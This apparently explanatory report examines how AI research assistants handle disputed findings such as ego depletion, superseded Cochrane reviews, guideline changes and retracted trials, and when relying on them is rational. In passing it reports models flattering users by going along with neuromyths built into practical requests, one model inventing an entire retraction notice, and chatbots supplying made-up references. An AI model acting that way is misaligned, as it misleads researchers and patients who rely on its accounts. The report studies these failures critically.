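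A short answer can cover all of this, for example: "Psychologists proposed in 1998 that using self-control leaves less of it for later. Three large studies with short tasks found almost no effect. Defenders of the idea said the first of these studies used an unsuitable task, but a later study led by one of those defenders also found very little. In 2025 a study with a 30-to-40-minute task found a moderate effect, which critics attribute to ordinary fatigue. The idea that a few minutes of willpower use up a special resource has little support."

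An assistant would be unfair if it presented the 2010 estimate as settled science and left out the critics, or if it called the theory debunked and left out the authors' reply and the 2025 study. *Dead Science Walking*, the position paper on AI research systems, comes close to the second. Its worked example imagines an AI system that reads only the early literature and proposes new ways to improve self-control based on ego depletion. The paper appeared months after the 2025 study. It mentions later debate in general terms, but the only evidence it gives against the theory is the 2016 replication. It didn't test a model on the question.

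Giving weak and strong arguments equal space is also unfair. Credentials don't settle this dispute, because both sides include respected psychologists. Counting papers doesn't settle it either. There are more than 1,000 experiments on ego depletion and only a handful of multi-laboratory studies, but the main analysis by Vohs and colleagues included as many people as about 49 experiments with 25 in each group, and the researchers could not drop it quietly if it failed.

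Arguments about the researchers' motives deserve no weight because they aren't evidence about self-control. Baumeister suspects that many of his critics attack the theory because they can't get their own to work, and someone could just as easily dismiss him for defending his life's work.

### Finding the other side

No published test seems to have asked models about ego depletion itself, but several have measured skills that a fair report requires. The most basic of these is finding the critics. Skarlinski and colleagues built ContraCrow on top of PaperQA2 to search for contradictions between papers, with the results given earlier. One human expert who tried the task volunteered that it was the hardest of the many the team had set. At PaperQA2's 2024 price of $1 to $3 per query, checking twenty claims with one query each would have cost $20 to $60, which is cheap compared with an expert's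 time.

A system that compared the 2010 meta-analysis with the 2016 replication would correctly report that they conflict, but that is only the first step in the checklist. It would still have to find the argument about the letter task and judge how good it is.

Ordinary search makes critical papers harder to find. *Dead Science Walking* points out that a question framed around a hypothesis tends to resemble abstracts that support the hypothesis more than reports of failed attempts to confirm it. Authors often leave negative findings out of titles and abstracts, too. A student who asks how to avoid ego depletion may therefore get mostly papers that assume it exists.

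In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2025) audited the finished answers of AI search engines and "deep research" agents by dividing them into separate statements and checking these against the cited sources. On debated questions, the systems often gave one-sided, highly confident answers. The deep research agents were less overconfident but still very one-sided, and many of their statements were not supported by the sources they cited.

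More searching therefore doesn't guarantee a more balanced answer, and an answer that mentions both sides may not give each its proper weight. For example, "Some studies find ego depletion and others do not" covers both sides but is almost useless, because it leaves out how strong the evidence is for each.

### Summaries that claim too much

A model can also distort a dispute by broadening each study's conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared models' summaries of scientific papers with the originals. According to *Dead Science Walking*, the summaries overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases and were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to broaden a claim.

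A model summarizing the ego depletion research could easily broaden its claims. "People who did a demanding task for 30 to 40 minutes did worse on the next one" could become "using willpower drains it". The negative results are just as easy to broaden. Vohs and colleagues found no significant effect with two particular procedures, and their results were compatible with effects up to 0.14, so "ego depletion does not exist" would go well beyond what they found. If a model broadened both claims, the two studies would seem to contradict each other, although a large effect after a long task is compatible with a tiny one after a short task.

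### Myths inside practical requests

Some models can identify a discredited idea when asked about it but go along with it when a user takes it for granted. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) showed this for neuromyths in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior in applied contexts*. Neuromyths are popular misconceptions about the brain and learning, such as the idea that students learn better when the teaching matches their visual or auditory "learning style".

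When the researchers presented myths as plain statements, the models recognised them better than people in earlier studies had. The models did much worse when a practical question relied on a myth, as when a teacher asks for materials for visual learners. They often helped with the request without disputing the myth.

Asking the models to correct unsupported assumptions made them much more likely to do so, while asking them to rely on scientific evidence made little difference. This is how a model would behave if it interpreted "use scientific evidence" as "find evidence for this plan." In any case, the models clearly had the information but did not provide it unprompted.

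A request about ego depletion could take the same form. A manager might ask for a schedule that puts difficult decisions first, "before people's willpower runs out". The schedule might be sensible, since people do get tired during a working day. A good assistant could write it and add one sentence saying that the theory behind the request is disputed.

Neuromyths are an easier case than most disputes because specialists broadly agree that they are wrong. To measure whether models know about failed replications, researchers could use the 100 psychology studies in the replication project mentioned earlier. About 36% replicated, so a model could score about 64% by always answering "failed". A better test would add equally surprising findings that held up, and ask about each finding both directly and inside a practical request. No published test of this kind seems to exist.

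### How often do researchers mention the critics?

Human authors don't set a high standard for models. In *Do rebuttals affect future science?*, Banobi, Branch and Hilborn (2011) tracked citations of a small set of prominent articles and their rebuttals. Later authors cited the originals far more often than the rebuttals, and the rebuttals did not reduce the originals' yearly citations. Most authors who cited only the original accepted its thesis uncritically. A few other authors cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the article it attacked.

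Rebuttals are often short comments that a researcher could overlook or reasonably reject, but large replications are much harder to miss. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) studied four large replications that each strongly contradicted a well-known psychology finding. Favourable citations of the original studies fell only slightly afterwards, and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most articles that cited an original study did not cite the replication.

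Researchers are entitled to keep believing a finding after a failed replication, as Baumeister does, but they should explain why. Only about half of the authors who cited both studies and still favoured the original defended it explicitly. A model's training text therefore probably contains even less of the defence than of the criticism.

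## Cochrane reviews whose conclusions changed: reporting superseded evidence

An assistant can check whether a finding like ego depletion is disputed by looking for its critics' papers. But a superseded paper that people still read and cite may have neither critics nor a notice from the journal, because it was careful work based on the evidence available at the time, and more evidence arrived later.

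The clearest examples of superseded evidence are systematic reviews, in which researchers gather the studies on a question and judge their combined findings. *Chapter IV* of Cochrane's handbook (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024) cites a study of how quickly 100 such reviews went out of date. The median review needed an update after 5.5 years, 23% needed one within two years, and 7% were already out of date when published.

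### How Cochrane replaces a review

To update a Cochrane review, its authors search again for studies, add any that qualify and redo the analysis. The new search must be less than 12 months old when the update is published. According to Cumpston and Flemyng, review authors should also check whether journals have corrected or retracted any study already included, and remove data that look fabricated. An old version may therefore include a fraudulent trial that the current version has dropped.

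The new version of a Cochrane review must be labelled as an update, and a "What's new" section lists the added studies and any change in the findings. It also gets its own citation if the authors ran a new search, as *Considerations from the risk of bias perspective for updating Cochrane reviews* explains. The DOI in a Cochrane citation contains the review's number and usually a version suffix, as in "CD001534.pub4". Cochrane keeps all citation versions since late 2003 publicly available through an "Other Versions" link.

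Most updates don't change a review's conclusion. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010 and found that 293 of them (43%) had been updated by June 2017. Of the 204 updates that pooled results for the main outcome, only eight changed the conclusion. An old version is therefore usually still a fair guide, so an assistant shouldn't dismiss it as wrong just because it is old. The user needs to know whether a newer version exists and whether its conclusion is different.

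### Questions made from 16,501 reviews

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested whether models know the current conclusions of Cochrane reviews. They collected the reviews' PubMed abstracts from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objectives into a short question and its conclusions into a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Two annotators, one a physician, checked 100 of the 16,501 question-verdict pairs and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

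Of the 1,535 questions in these reviews that had more than one version, 512 (33%) had a verdict that changed. This share is much higher than eight in 204, partly because the Munich team compared up to nine versions of a review over more than two decades. The annotators checked all 512 by hand. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, so an outdated answer is often too doubtful.

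A change in the other direction concerns necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies. The question is whether probiotics reduce the risk.

- **2014:** AlFaleh and colleagues concluded that probiotics prevent severe cases and deaths, and that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice". The verdict is "supported".
- **2023:** Sharif and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and asked for further large trials. The verdict is "not enough information".

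Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited the 2014 Cochrane review. The citation was clearly out of date, but the answer is harder to judge. GPT-4o mini had instructions to choose a definite verdict even if the authors had only low or moderate certainty. By that rule, the 2023 conclusion might still count as "supported". A good answer would have cited the 2023 version and mentioned the low certainty, which a one-word verdict can't express.

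Another of the team's examples has a wrong date. They quote a 2011 review of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections as asking for better studies, and contrast it with the 2019 version. But *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children* (2011) already concludes in its abstract that antibiotics "appear to reduce the risk" of another infection, with a small benefit. Williams and Craig (2019) reach nearly the same conclusion in the update, which has the same title. The quotation probably comes from an earlier version, which would mean that even researchers who study versions can mix them up.

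### Scores close to guessing

The team gave eight models the questions without any documents. The table shows their macro-F1 scores, and the last row gives the calculated score for picking one of the three verdicts at random.

| Model | All 16,501 questions | 512 changed questions, marked by latest verdict | Same questions, marked by outdated verdict | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 39.4% |
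| Mistral 24B | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 37.1% |
| Random choice | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33.3% |

Vladika and colleagues interpret these results as consistent reliance on outdated knowledge. The last row suggests a weaker conclusion, because on the changed questions the models did about as well as random choice, whichever verdict counted as correct. GPT-4o, Mistral and DeepSeek gave the outdated answer somewhat more often than chance would explain, but Llama and OLMo did not. A model's tendency to favor one verdict also affects the result. A model that always answered "not enough information" would give the outdated answer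 46% of the time, even with no knowledge of the reviews.

The models clearly could not report the current verdicts, but their scores are weak evidence that they were repeating the old ones. The models' explanations are better evidence. The team read many of them and found that references to outdated work were the most common reason for a wrong verdict.

Every model scored higher on the full set than on the questions whose verdict changed. The full set is the nearest substitute for questions whose verdict never changed, which make up most of it but have no separate score. Recall of outdated verdicts could explain the gap, but the changed questions could also be harder, because a verdict is more likely to change when the original evidence was finely balanced.

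The test is also becoming outdated because its "latest" verdicts stop in January 2024. A model that correctly reports a verdict from a 2025 update could lose marks.

### Why the older version is easier to find

Vladika and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the models having seen older findings more often, since these have had longer to spread through websites, news and later studies. They could check this for OLMo, whose training text is public, and found that the titles of older reviews appear in it more often than those of newer ones. Scores on the full set were also lower for newer reviews. The average for every year after 2016 was below that of every earlier year, although the models' training text ran into 2023.

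Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Citation of updated and co-published Cochrane Methodology Reviews*, counted citations of six Cochrane reviews about research methods and of their eight updates. All six originals continued to gain citations after an update came out.

| Year after the update | Median citations of the original | Median citations of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 20 | 2 |
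| Second | 24 | 14 |
| Third | 19 | 18 |
| Fourth | 13 | 21 |
| Fifth | 10 | 30 |

The typical update did not overtake the original in citations until its fourth year. With so few reviews, the differences could be due to chance, but the pattern makes sense because authors often cite papers they saved years ago.

The most extreme case was a review on conflicts of interest, whose original version gained 485 citations in the five years after the update, while the update gained 105. The conclusion had not changed, so citing the old version did little harm. The only review whose conclusions changed was about recruiting people for trials. Its original gained 18 citations, while its three updates gained 78, 78 and 177. Perhaps researchers are more likely to notice an update when its conclusions change, though one review can't establish that.

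A search engine that ranks papers partly by citations tends to put the older version first. Topic matching does little to correct this, because two versions of a review usually share a title and much of their text. An assistant that reads only the top few results might miss the update. None of the tests described here counted how often search returned an old version instead of the current one, so it is unclear how common this problem is.

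### Guidelines that have changed

Clinical guidelines are also revised, and following an outdated one can directly harm a patient. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built multiple-choice questions from 721 real guideline changes. The options included the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

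Without search, GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15%. The small Llama 3.2 3B chose the current advice 54% of the time and the outdated advice 27%. These results are more informative than the Cochrane scores, because a model that guessed would choose the old and new advice equally often. GPT-5 chose the new advice nearly five times as often, so strong models tend to favour current guidance. They still did gradually worse on more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the end of their training data.

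The models were much worse at identifying when advice was valid. When Guan and colleagues asked what an older guideline had recommended, accuracy was between 25% and 54% of the level for current advice. They also asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether the old and new recommendations were valid. GPT-5 put the change in the right year in fewer than 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern. A model like this might give current advice but fail to recognise that a user's document is out of date.

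### Does retrieval repair the answers?

Vladika and colleagues tried a simple form of retrieval, adding the abstract of the first PubMed result to each changed question. It helped all five models they tested. Qwen's F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.42 and GPT-4o's from 0.31 to 0.40, but DeepSeek's rose only from 0.32 to 0.35. The first result might have been the current review, an old version or a different paper, and the team did not separate these cases.

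More elaborate search did not reliably improve accuracy. When Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 to ToolUniverse, the collection that includes the retraction checker described earlier, its accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3%. With Biomni, a biomedical agent, it fell to 76.6%. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about one percentage point in either direction. In one failure they examined, the system had found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents and the model answered incorrectly. They attribute most of the errors to conflicts among the retrieved documents, though one case can't show how common this is.

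A model given the right text can still apply it incompletely. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. GPT-5 marked the answers, and two clinicians checked a sample of 300.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
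|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

The standard in the last column is strict, since an answer can omit a detail and still be safe. The clinicians judged 144 of the 300 answers in their sample incomplete, and 61 of those were clinically wrong. A typical serious error is leaving out a condition on who should get a treatment.

Surprisingly few answers repeated the old advice. Qwen3-4B did so in 5.9% of cases. An instruction to prefer the updated evidence reduced this to 4.3% but hardly changed the share of complete answers (58.5% to 59.3%). Models that almost always pick a labelled corrected text, as in the EU law test, may therefore still leave out details when they write the new recommendation themselves.

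So retrieval prevents most reporting of superseded evidence if it returns the current version and little else. But none of these experiments covers a student who uploads the 2014 probiotics review and asks only for a summary. In that case, the assistant would have to look for a newer version without being asked.

### What date-aware retrieval does

The simplest date-aware method lowers a document's rank as it ages. One possible formula is:

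score = relevance × 2^(−age ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of five years, a search in 2026 would multiply the relevance of the 2014 probiotics review by 0.19 and that of the 2023 version by 0.66. The old version would need to be about 3.5 times as relevant as the new one to rank first. But age is a poor guide to whether a paper has been replaced. The same formula would multiply the relevance of a 2005 trial by 0.05, even if nobody had run a better trial since.

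Grouping versions avoids this problem. The software can treat two Cochrane reviews with the same number as versions of one review, keep the latest, and attach a note to the older one. PubMed's update links allow the same check. The 2005 trial keeps its place because it has no later version. The software should also give the model each review's search date, since a review published in 2023 may include no studies from that year.

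A hand-picked collection of current documents excludes many old versions, but it goes out of date when a document is revised. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that answers from the guidelines of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. Its developers copied the guidelines on 16 July 2025, so the copy lacks any later changes until someone updates it.

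### When the newer version is not better

A newer review may answer a different question. Cumpston and Flemyng describe a malaria review that compared several treatments. The update kept only the comparisons involving one drug combination and changed the title to match. They also describe a review of all treatments for shoulder pain, which Cochrane split by type of treatment. Cochrane later split the physiotherapy review again. Someone who wants to compare physiotherapy with other treatments may find the old, broad review more useful than any of its successors. Since April 2025, Cochrane has given authors a framework for deciding when the question or methods have changed enough to need a new review.

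The added studies may also be weaker. One update of a review on the cholesterol drug atorvastatin added uncontrolled studies, which have no comparison group. They strengthened the findings because the reviewers could compare them with the trials. In other reviews, such studies could introduce bias that the earlier version had avoided.

Standards for judging evidence also change. Cochrane now grades the certainty of evidence more formally than many early reviews did, so a more cautious conclusion doesn't necessarily mean new trials had unfavourable results. This may partly explain the more cautious tone of the 2023 probiotics review.

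The objection is strong against a rule that always prefers the latest paper on a topic, because a hasty 2026 review by a new team can easily be worse than a careful one from 2020. It is much weaker against preferring the latest version of the same review, because an update normally keeps the earlier studies and adds to them. An assistant should therefore use the latest version of a review by default and check whether its question, types of study or grading methods have changed.

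For the student with the 2014 review, two sentences would be enough: "Cochrane published a newer version of this review in 2023. The newer version rates the evidence as low to moderate certainty and recommends more large trials."

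## Leaving the vetting of sources to an assistant

To check one paper's standing by hand, a researcher has to open the publisher's page, look for a notice or a newer version, and search for critics. This takes several minutes per paper, so 60 references could easily take a day, and the researcher would have to repeat some of the work before publication in case a journal has since retracted one. Software can look up all 60 in a retraction database in seconds, so it is tempting to leave the whole job to an assistant.

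### When relying on others is rational

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that relying on other people's knowledge can be rational. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, although he doesn't have the evidence himself. He could learn enough to check some of his beliefs, but not all of them, because there is too much evidence and much of it takes years of training to understand.

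Hardwig argues that someone with no evidence for a claim can still rationally believe it if they have good reasons to think that another person has good evidence for it, even if they could never follow that evidence themselves. Someone who insisted on judging everything alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig thinks that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and make their own diagnosis.

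He also requires that a chain of people relying on each other end with someone who has the evidence, and an assistant can fail this condition. When an assistant looks up a retraction, the user relies on the assistant, the assistant relies on Crossref, and Crossref relies on the journal, whose editors looked into the case. When a model answers from memory, the chain may not end with anyone who has the evidence. In Thelwall's test, one model made up an entire retraction notice, and a user who believed it would have been relying on an investigation that never took place.

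Hardwig thinks that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence only about the expert, not for the expert's claim. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects this part of the argument but agrees that experts have to depend on one another. The disagreement makes little practical difference here, because on either view, how much an assistant's answer should count depends on how reliable the assistant is.

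### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Delegation also looks better because people vet sources badly themselves. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted clinical trials through the medical literature and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from 312 of them. Of those reviews, 324 (38%) were published after at least one of the trials they used had been retracted.

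The reviews contained 3,902 meta-analyses that the researchers could reproduce exactly. They then repeated each one without the retracted trials:

| Change in the pooled result | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The effect gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

A 2006 review, for example, compared droperidol with granisetron as drugs against nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, patients given droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick. Journals later retracted 16 of the trials, and the remaining three showed no clear difference between the drugs.

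The researchers did not remove sound trials for comparison. Removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can change its result, and results based on fewer trials did change more often. Statistical significance also changed about as often when the retraction was unrelated to the data (16.0%) as when it was related (15.7%). The table therefore shows how much these results depended on retracted trials, not how often false data had misled the reviewers.

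Xu and colleagues then followed the 68 reviews with the most serious changes and found that 157 guideline documents had used evidence from them. Those documents did not necessarily give bad advice. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery drew on the droperidol review but did not use its comparison with granisetron. A 2019 guideline on infertility is more worrying. It advised against offering one class of drugs alone, on the grounds that these drugs were no better than the standard drug, clomiphene. In a review behind that advice, one comparison reversed direction and became significant once the researchers removed a retracted trial. But that comparison was of the number of egg follicles, so the advice on treating infertility could still be right.

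This harm arose without AI. People chose the trials and wrote the guidelines, the earliest of which dates from 2009. People also fail to catch bad papers that no database has flagged, as happened when researchers cited the invented disease bixonimania. Its inventor, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, told the fact-checking network SEE Check that the hoax had exposed "the vulnerability of humans" as well as that of AI.

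A look-up just before publication could have caught a retraction in most of the 324 reviews, apart from any already in press. It would not have helped with the other 523, because the journals had not yet retracted the trials. Someone would have had to keep checking after publication, and authors rarely act on later retractions. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. Software could easily repeat the check every month for years, which would be tedious for a person.

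### Judging an assistant as one would judge an expert

None of this shows that a particular assistant deserves trust. Jodi Schneider, who studied the retracted omega-3 trial, told Khedkar that researchers should not rely on anything an AI tool tells them. That advice is safe, but following it strictly would mean checking everything by hand, which most people already fail to do.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) takes a more useful approach in *Experts*, which asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. It lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments and replies to each other, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments by experts, signs of bias, and past success. Some of these work much better than others for judging an assistant.

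According to Goldman, an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson has. Someone who doesn't know a field often can't judge an expert's answers when they are given, but some answers become easy to check later. Today, only a specialist can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see.

Testing an assistant on retractions is even easier, because the publisher's page shows whether a paper has been retracted. A user could pick 20 retracted papers and 20 sound ones from their own field and ask the assistant about all 40. If it caught all 20 retractions, its true miss rate would probably be below 14%. The papers should be obscure, since famous cases would make the assistant look more reliable than it is. The user should also repeat the test occasionally, because companies change their products.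 Consensus improved a great deal within about two months, but an update could also make an assistant worse.

A user can't easily build such a record for disputes. It may take decades to find out which side was right, and by then the assistant will no longer exist in the same form.

**Credentials** have a rough equivalent in published tests, but most of those cover older versions of the products.

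Bias is often fairly easy to investigate. Goldman cites a comparison of studies on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A user can find out who sells an assistant. Elsevier, for instance, sells one and publishes thousands of journals, so it would be worth testing whether the assistant treats criticism of Elsevier's papers differently.

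**Replies to critics** are harder to use. Goldman thinks a layperson who can't follow the evidence may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. He is much more doubtful about judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they reply, because good coaching can produce that. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly to almost any objection, whether or not they are right, so their replies are weak evidence of knowledge.

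This test works better on the researchers whose dispute the assistant describes. An assistant that sets out both sides' arguments over ego depletion, for example, lets the reader judge how each side replies to the other, but a reader given only a verdict has to trust the assistant.

### Why a second model adds little

A natural way to check one assistant is to ask another. Goldman shows when this kind of agreement is worth something. Suppose expert X supports a claim and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence only if:

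P(Y agrees, given that X supports the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees, given that X supports the claim and it is false)

A guru's devoted follower fails this condition. The follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the agreement of a thousand such followers adds no evidence to the guru's own word. The same is true of followers who agree only some of the time, if they are as likely to agree with the guru's mistakes as with the guru's correct answers.

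Agreement between language models trained on similar text adds little evidence, as the misses they shared in Thelwall's test show. If GPT OSS supports the claim "this paper has not been retracted", Gemma agrees more than 99.9% of the time when the claim is true and in 129 of 132 cases (98%) when it is false. With one retraction per 500 papers, GPT OSS's answer lowers the chance of a retraction from 0.200% to 0.164%, and Gemma's agreement lowers it only to 0.160%. If Gemma's misses had been independent of GPT OSS's, the chance would have fallen to about 0.139%.

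Checking a database is much better than asking a second model, because the database entry comes from the journal's notice, not training text. But two assistants that both get their retraction data from OpenAlex will usually make the same mistakes.

### What users do with citations

Users apply these tests unevenly. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers using chatbots for half an hour on tasks from their own work. Participants thought aloud and didn't know beforehand that the study was about checking.

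Nine of the 16 participants said they did not trust language models but used them anyway because they found them useful. Six put off checking until they needed the information for something like a thesis or an article. By then they may have forgotten which claims they never checked. When participants asked for a summary of a paper, they checked some details if they knew the paper and often accepted the summary if they didn't. This habit is poorly suited to catching retractions, since people are least likely to have heard about problems with a paper they don't know. One participant checked a quotation, found it accurate, and did not check the next two.

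Checking was also hard. Links led to missing or unrelated pages. One researcher asked for sources three times and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Another rejected a paper because Consensus had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. A law student compared ChatGPT with Gemini and was pleased to find "some common answer", although such agreement may mean very little.

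Participants mainly checked whether a source existed, whether its author and journal were reputable, and whether it supported the claim. Visani Scozzi and colleagues do not report anyone looking for a retraction or later criticism. Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine would have passed all three checks, since it exists, appeared in *The Lancet* and does suggest a link with autism. Sixteen participants are too few to estimate how common these habits are, and the observers probably missed some quick decisions not to check.

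In a larger experiment on how citations affect trust, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*). Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others saw citations to random pages from earlier participants' questions.

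Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so a single citation seems to produce most of the increase in trust.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. By a rough calculation, chance could explain the smaller increase. The model also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small effects look more certain than they are.

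Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and "checking" just meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. Probably fewer people read a source. But the questions were casual and nothing depended on the answers, so a researcher preparing an article might check more.

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. This doesn't prove that checking reduced their trust, because they chose when to check and may have checked answers they already doubted. When they checked random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Their trust in the chatbot's later answers also did not fall. Either they did not notice that the web address had nothing to do with the answer, or they did not hold it against the chatbot.

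An assistant should therefore put a retraction warning in the answer itself. For the tamoxifen article, Consensus gave only a link to the publisher's page. If users behave like Ding's participants, more than nine in ten would miss a warning that appears only there.

### Illusions of understanding

Even an assistant that is usually right could make its users worse at judging research. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, examine several roles that scientists imagine for AI, including two that the paper calls the Oracle and the Arbiter. The Oracle searches, evaluates and summarises the literature, and the Arbiter judges the merit of studies and whether they would replicate. An assistant that vets sources does some of both.

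Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, warn that people who trust AI tools can come to believe they understand more than they do. They cite experiments in which people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and a study in which students overestimated what they knew after answering test questions with help from AI. Similarly, a researcher who reads that a finding is "widely disputed" may feel able to judge the dispute without knowing any of the arguments. Users may also think that an assistant has no point of view, even though its answers reflect its developers' choices and the text it learned from.

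Their other worry is about science as a whole. Farmers who grow a single crop gain efficiency but risk losing everything to one pest. Similarly, if most researchers vet their sources with the same few tools, one error can spread widely, as OpenAlex's false retraction marks did. Individual researchers make more mistakes, but they don't all make the same mistake at once.

Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that some of these illusions are older than AI, and that the risks may be low for routine tasks or when people use AI within their own expertise. Looking up a retraction is a very routine task. Typing a DOI into a database teaches a researcher little about the paper, so little is lost when software does it.

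*Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* responds to a different article that raises a similar concern about scientists, and objects that the article mistakes the limitations of individuals for failures of the whole system. This is a good point, because reviewers and rival researchers can correct one person's misjudgement, but it is weaker if they rely on the same assistant.

A researcher who cites a PDF saved years ago without checking anything may have as strong an illusion of knowing the paper's standing as one who relies on an assistant. The experiments Messeri and Crockett cite did not test researchers vetting sources, so they don't show whether an assistant would weaken or strengthen this illusion. An assistant that looks up the record would probably weaken it for retractions. The danger of strengthening it seems real for disputes, though, because a researcher can easily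 read a short verdict instead of the critics.

### Look-ups, judgements and responsibility

How much a user gives up therefore depends on the question:

| Question for the assistant | What the user hands over | How the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Has the journal retracted this paper? | A look-up | Open the notice |
| Is there a newer version of this review? | A look-up | Open the newer version |
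| Why did the journal retract it? | A look-up if the notice gives a reason, otherwise a guess | Read the notice |
| Who has criticised this paper? | A search and some judgement | Read the critics, though some may be missing |
| Are the critics right? | A judgement | Weigh the evidence or ask a specialist |

A user can reasonably delegate the look-ups if the assistant consults a current record, links to it and reports when a search fails. The user can spend the time saved on the last two questions, where current systems are weaker. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for every stage of research, finds that the tools are better at producing results than at verifying that those results are scientifically valid.

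Judgements need more care, but delegating one is sometimes reasonable. A patient with no scientific training may judge a dispute between specialists worse than a good assistant would. Hardwig's argument applies to this patient if there is good reason to trust the assistant. He also suggests a sensible middle course, in which laypeople ask specialists who has done the best work on a question and whether that work has drawn significant criticism. An assistant can answer the same questions with names and links.

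Researchers have less excuse for leaving vetting to an assistant in their own fields, because other people rely on them as experts. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself is the right ideal for experts, even though it is a poor one for everyone else. Goldman's condition on agreement supports this. If ten specialists all repeat one assistant's verdict on a disputed paper, a layperson has only one independent opinion to go on.

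Journal policies leave authors responsible for vetting their sources. The ICMJE's recommendations for medical journals make authors responsible for checking that they don't cite retracted articles, except to discuss the retraction. They also hold people responsible for any material they prepared with AI, and rule out chatbots as authors because a chatbot can't take responsibility. Universities have similar policies. The University of Edinburgh tells its users that they are responsible for due diligence on AI output they share. An author can use software to look up a source's status, but is still responsible if the article cites a retracted trial by mistake.

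Many journals also require authors to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure doesn't show that anyone checked the sources. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), which draws on Messeri and Crockett, argues that the main risk is letting plausible output replace a researcher's own understanding and justification. An author who declares "we used an assistant to vet the references" meets the disclosure rule but may still be unable to explain why a disputed source deserves to be cited.

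Responsibility is less clear after publication. Xu and colleagues want review authors to check several databases before they finish, and to work with editors on an updated version if a journal later retracts a trial they included. They accept that, until such an update, the review's users have to do the checking. These include doctors and guideline panels, who would have to look up the review and every trial in it.
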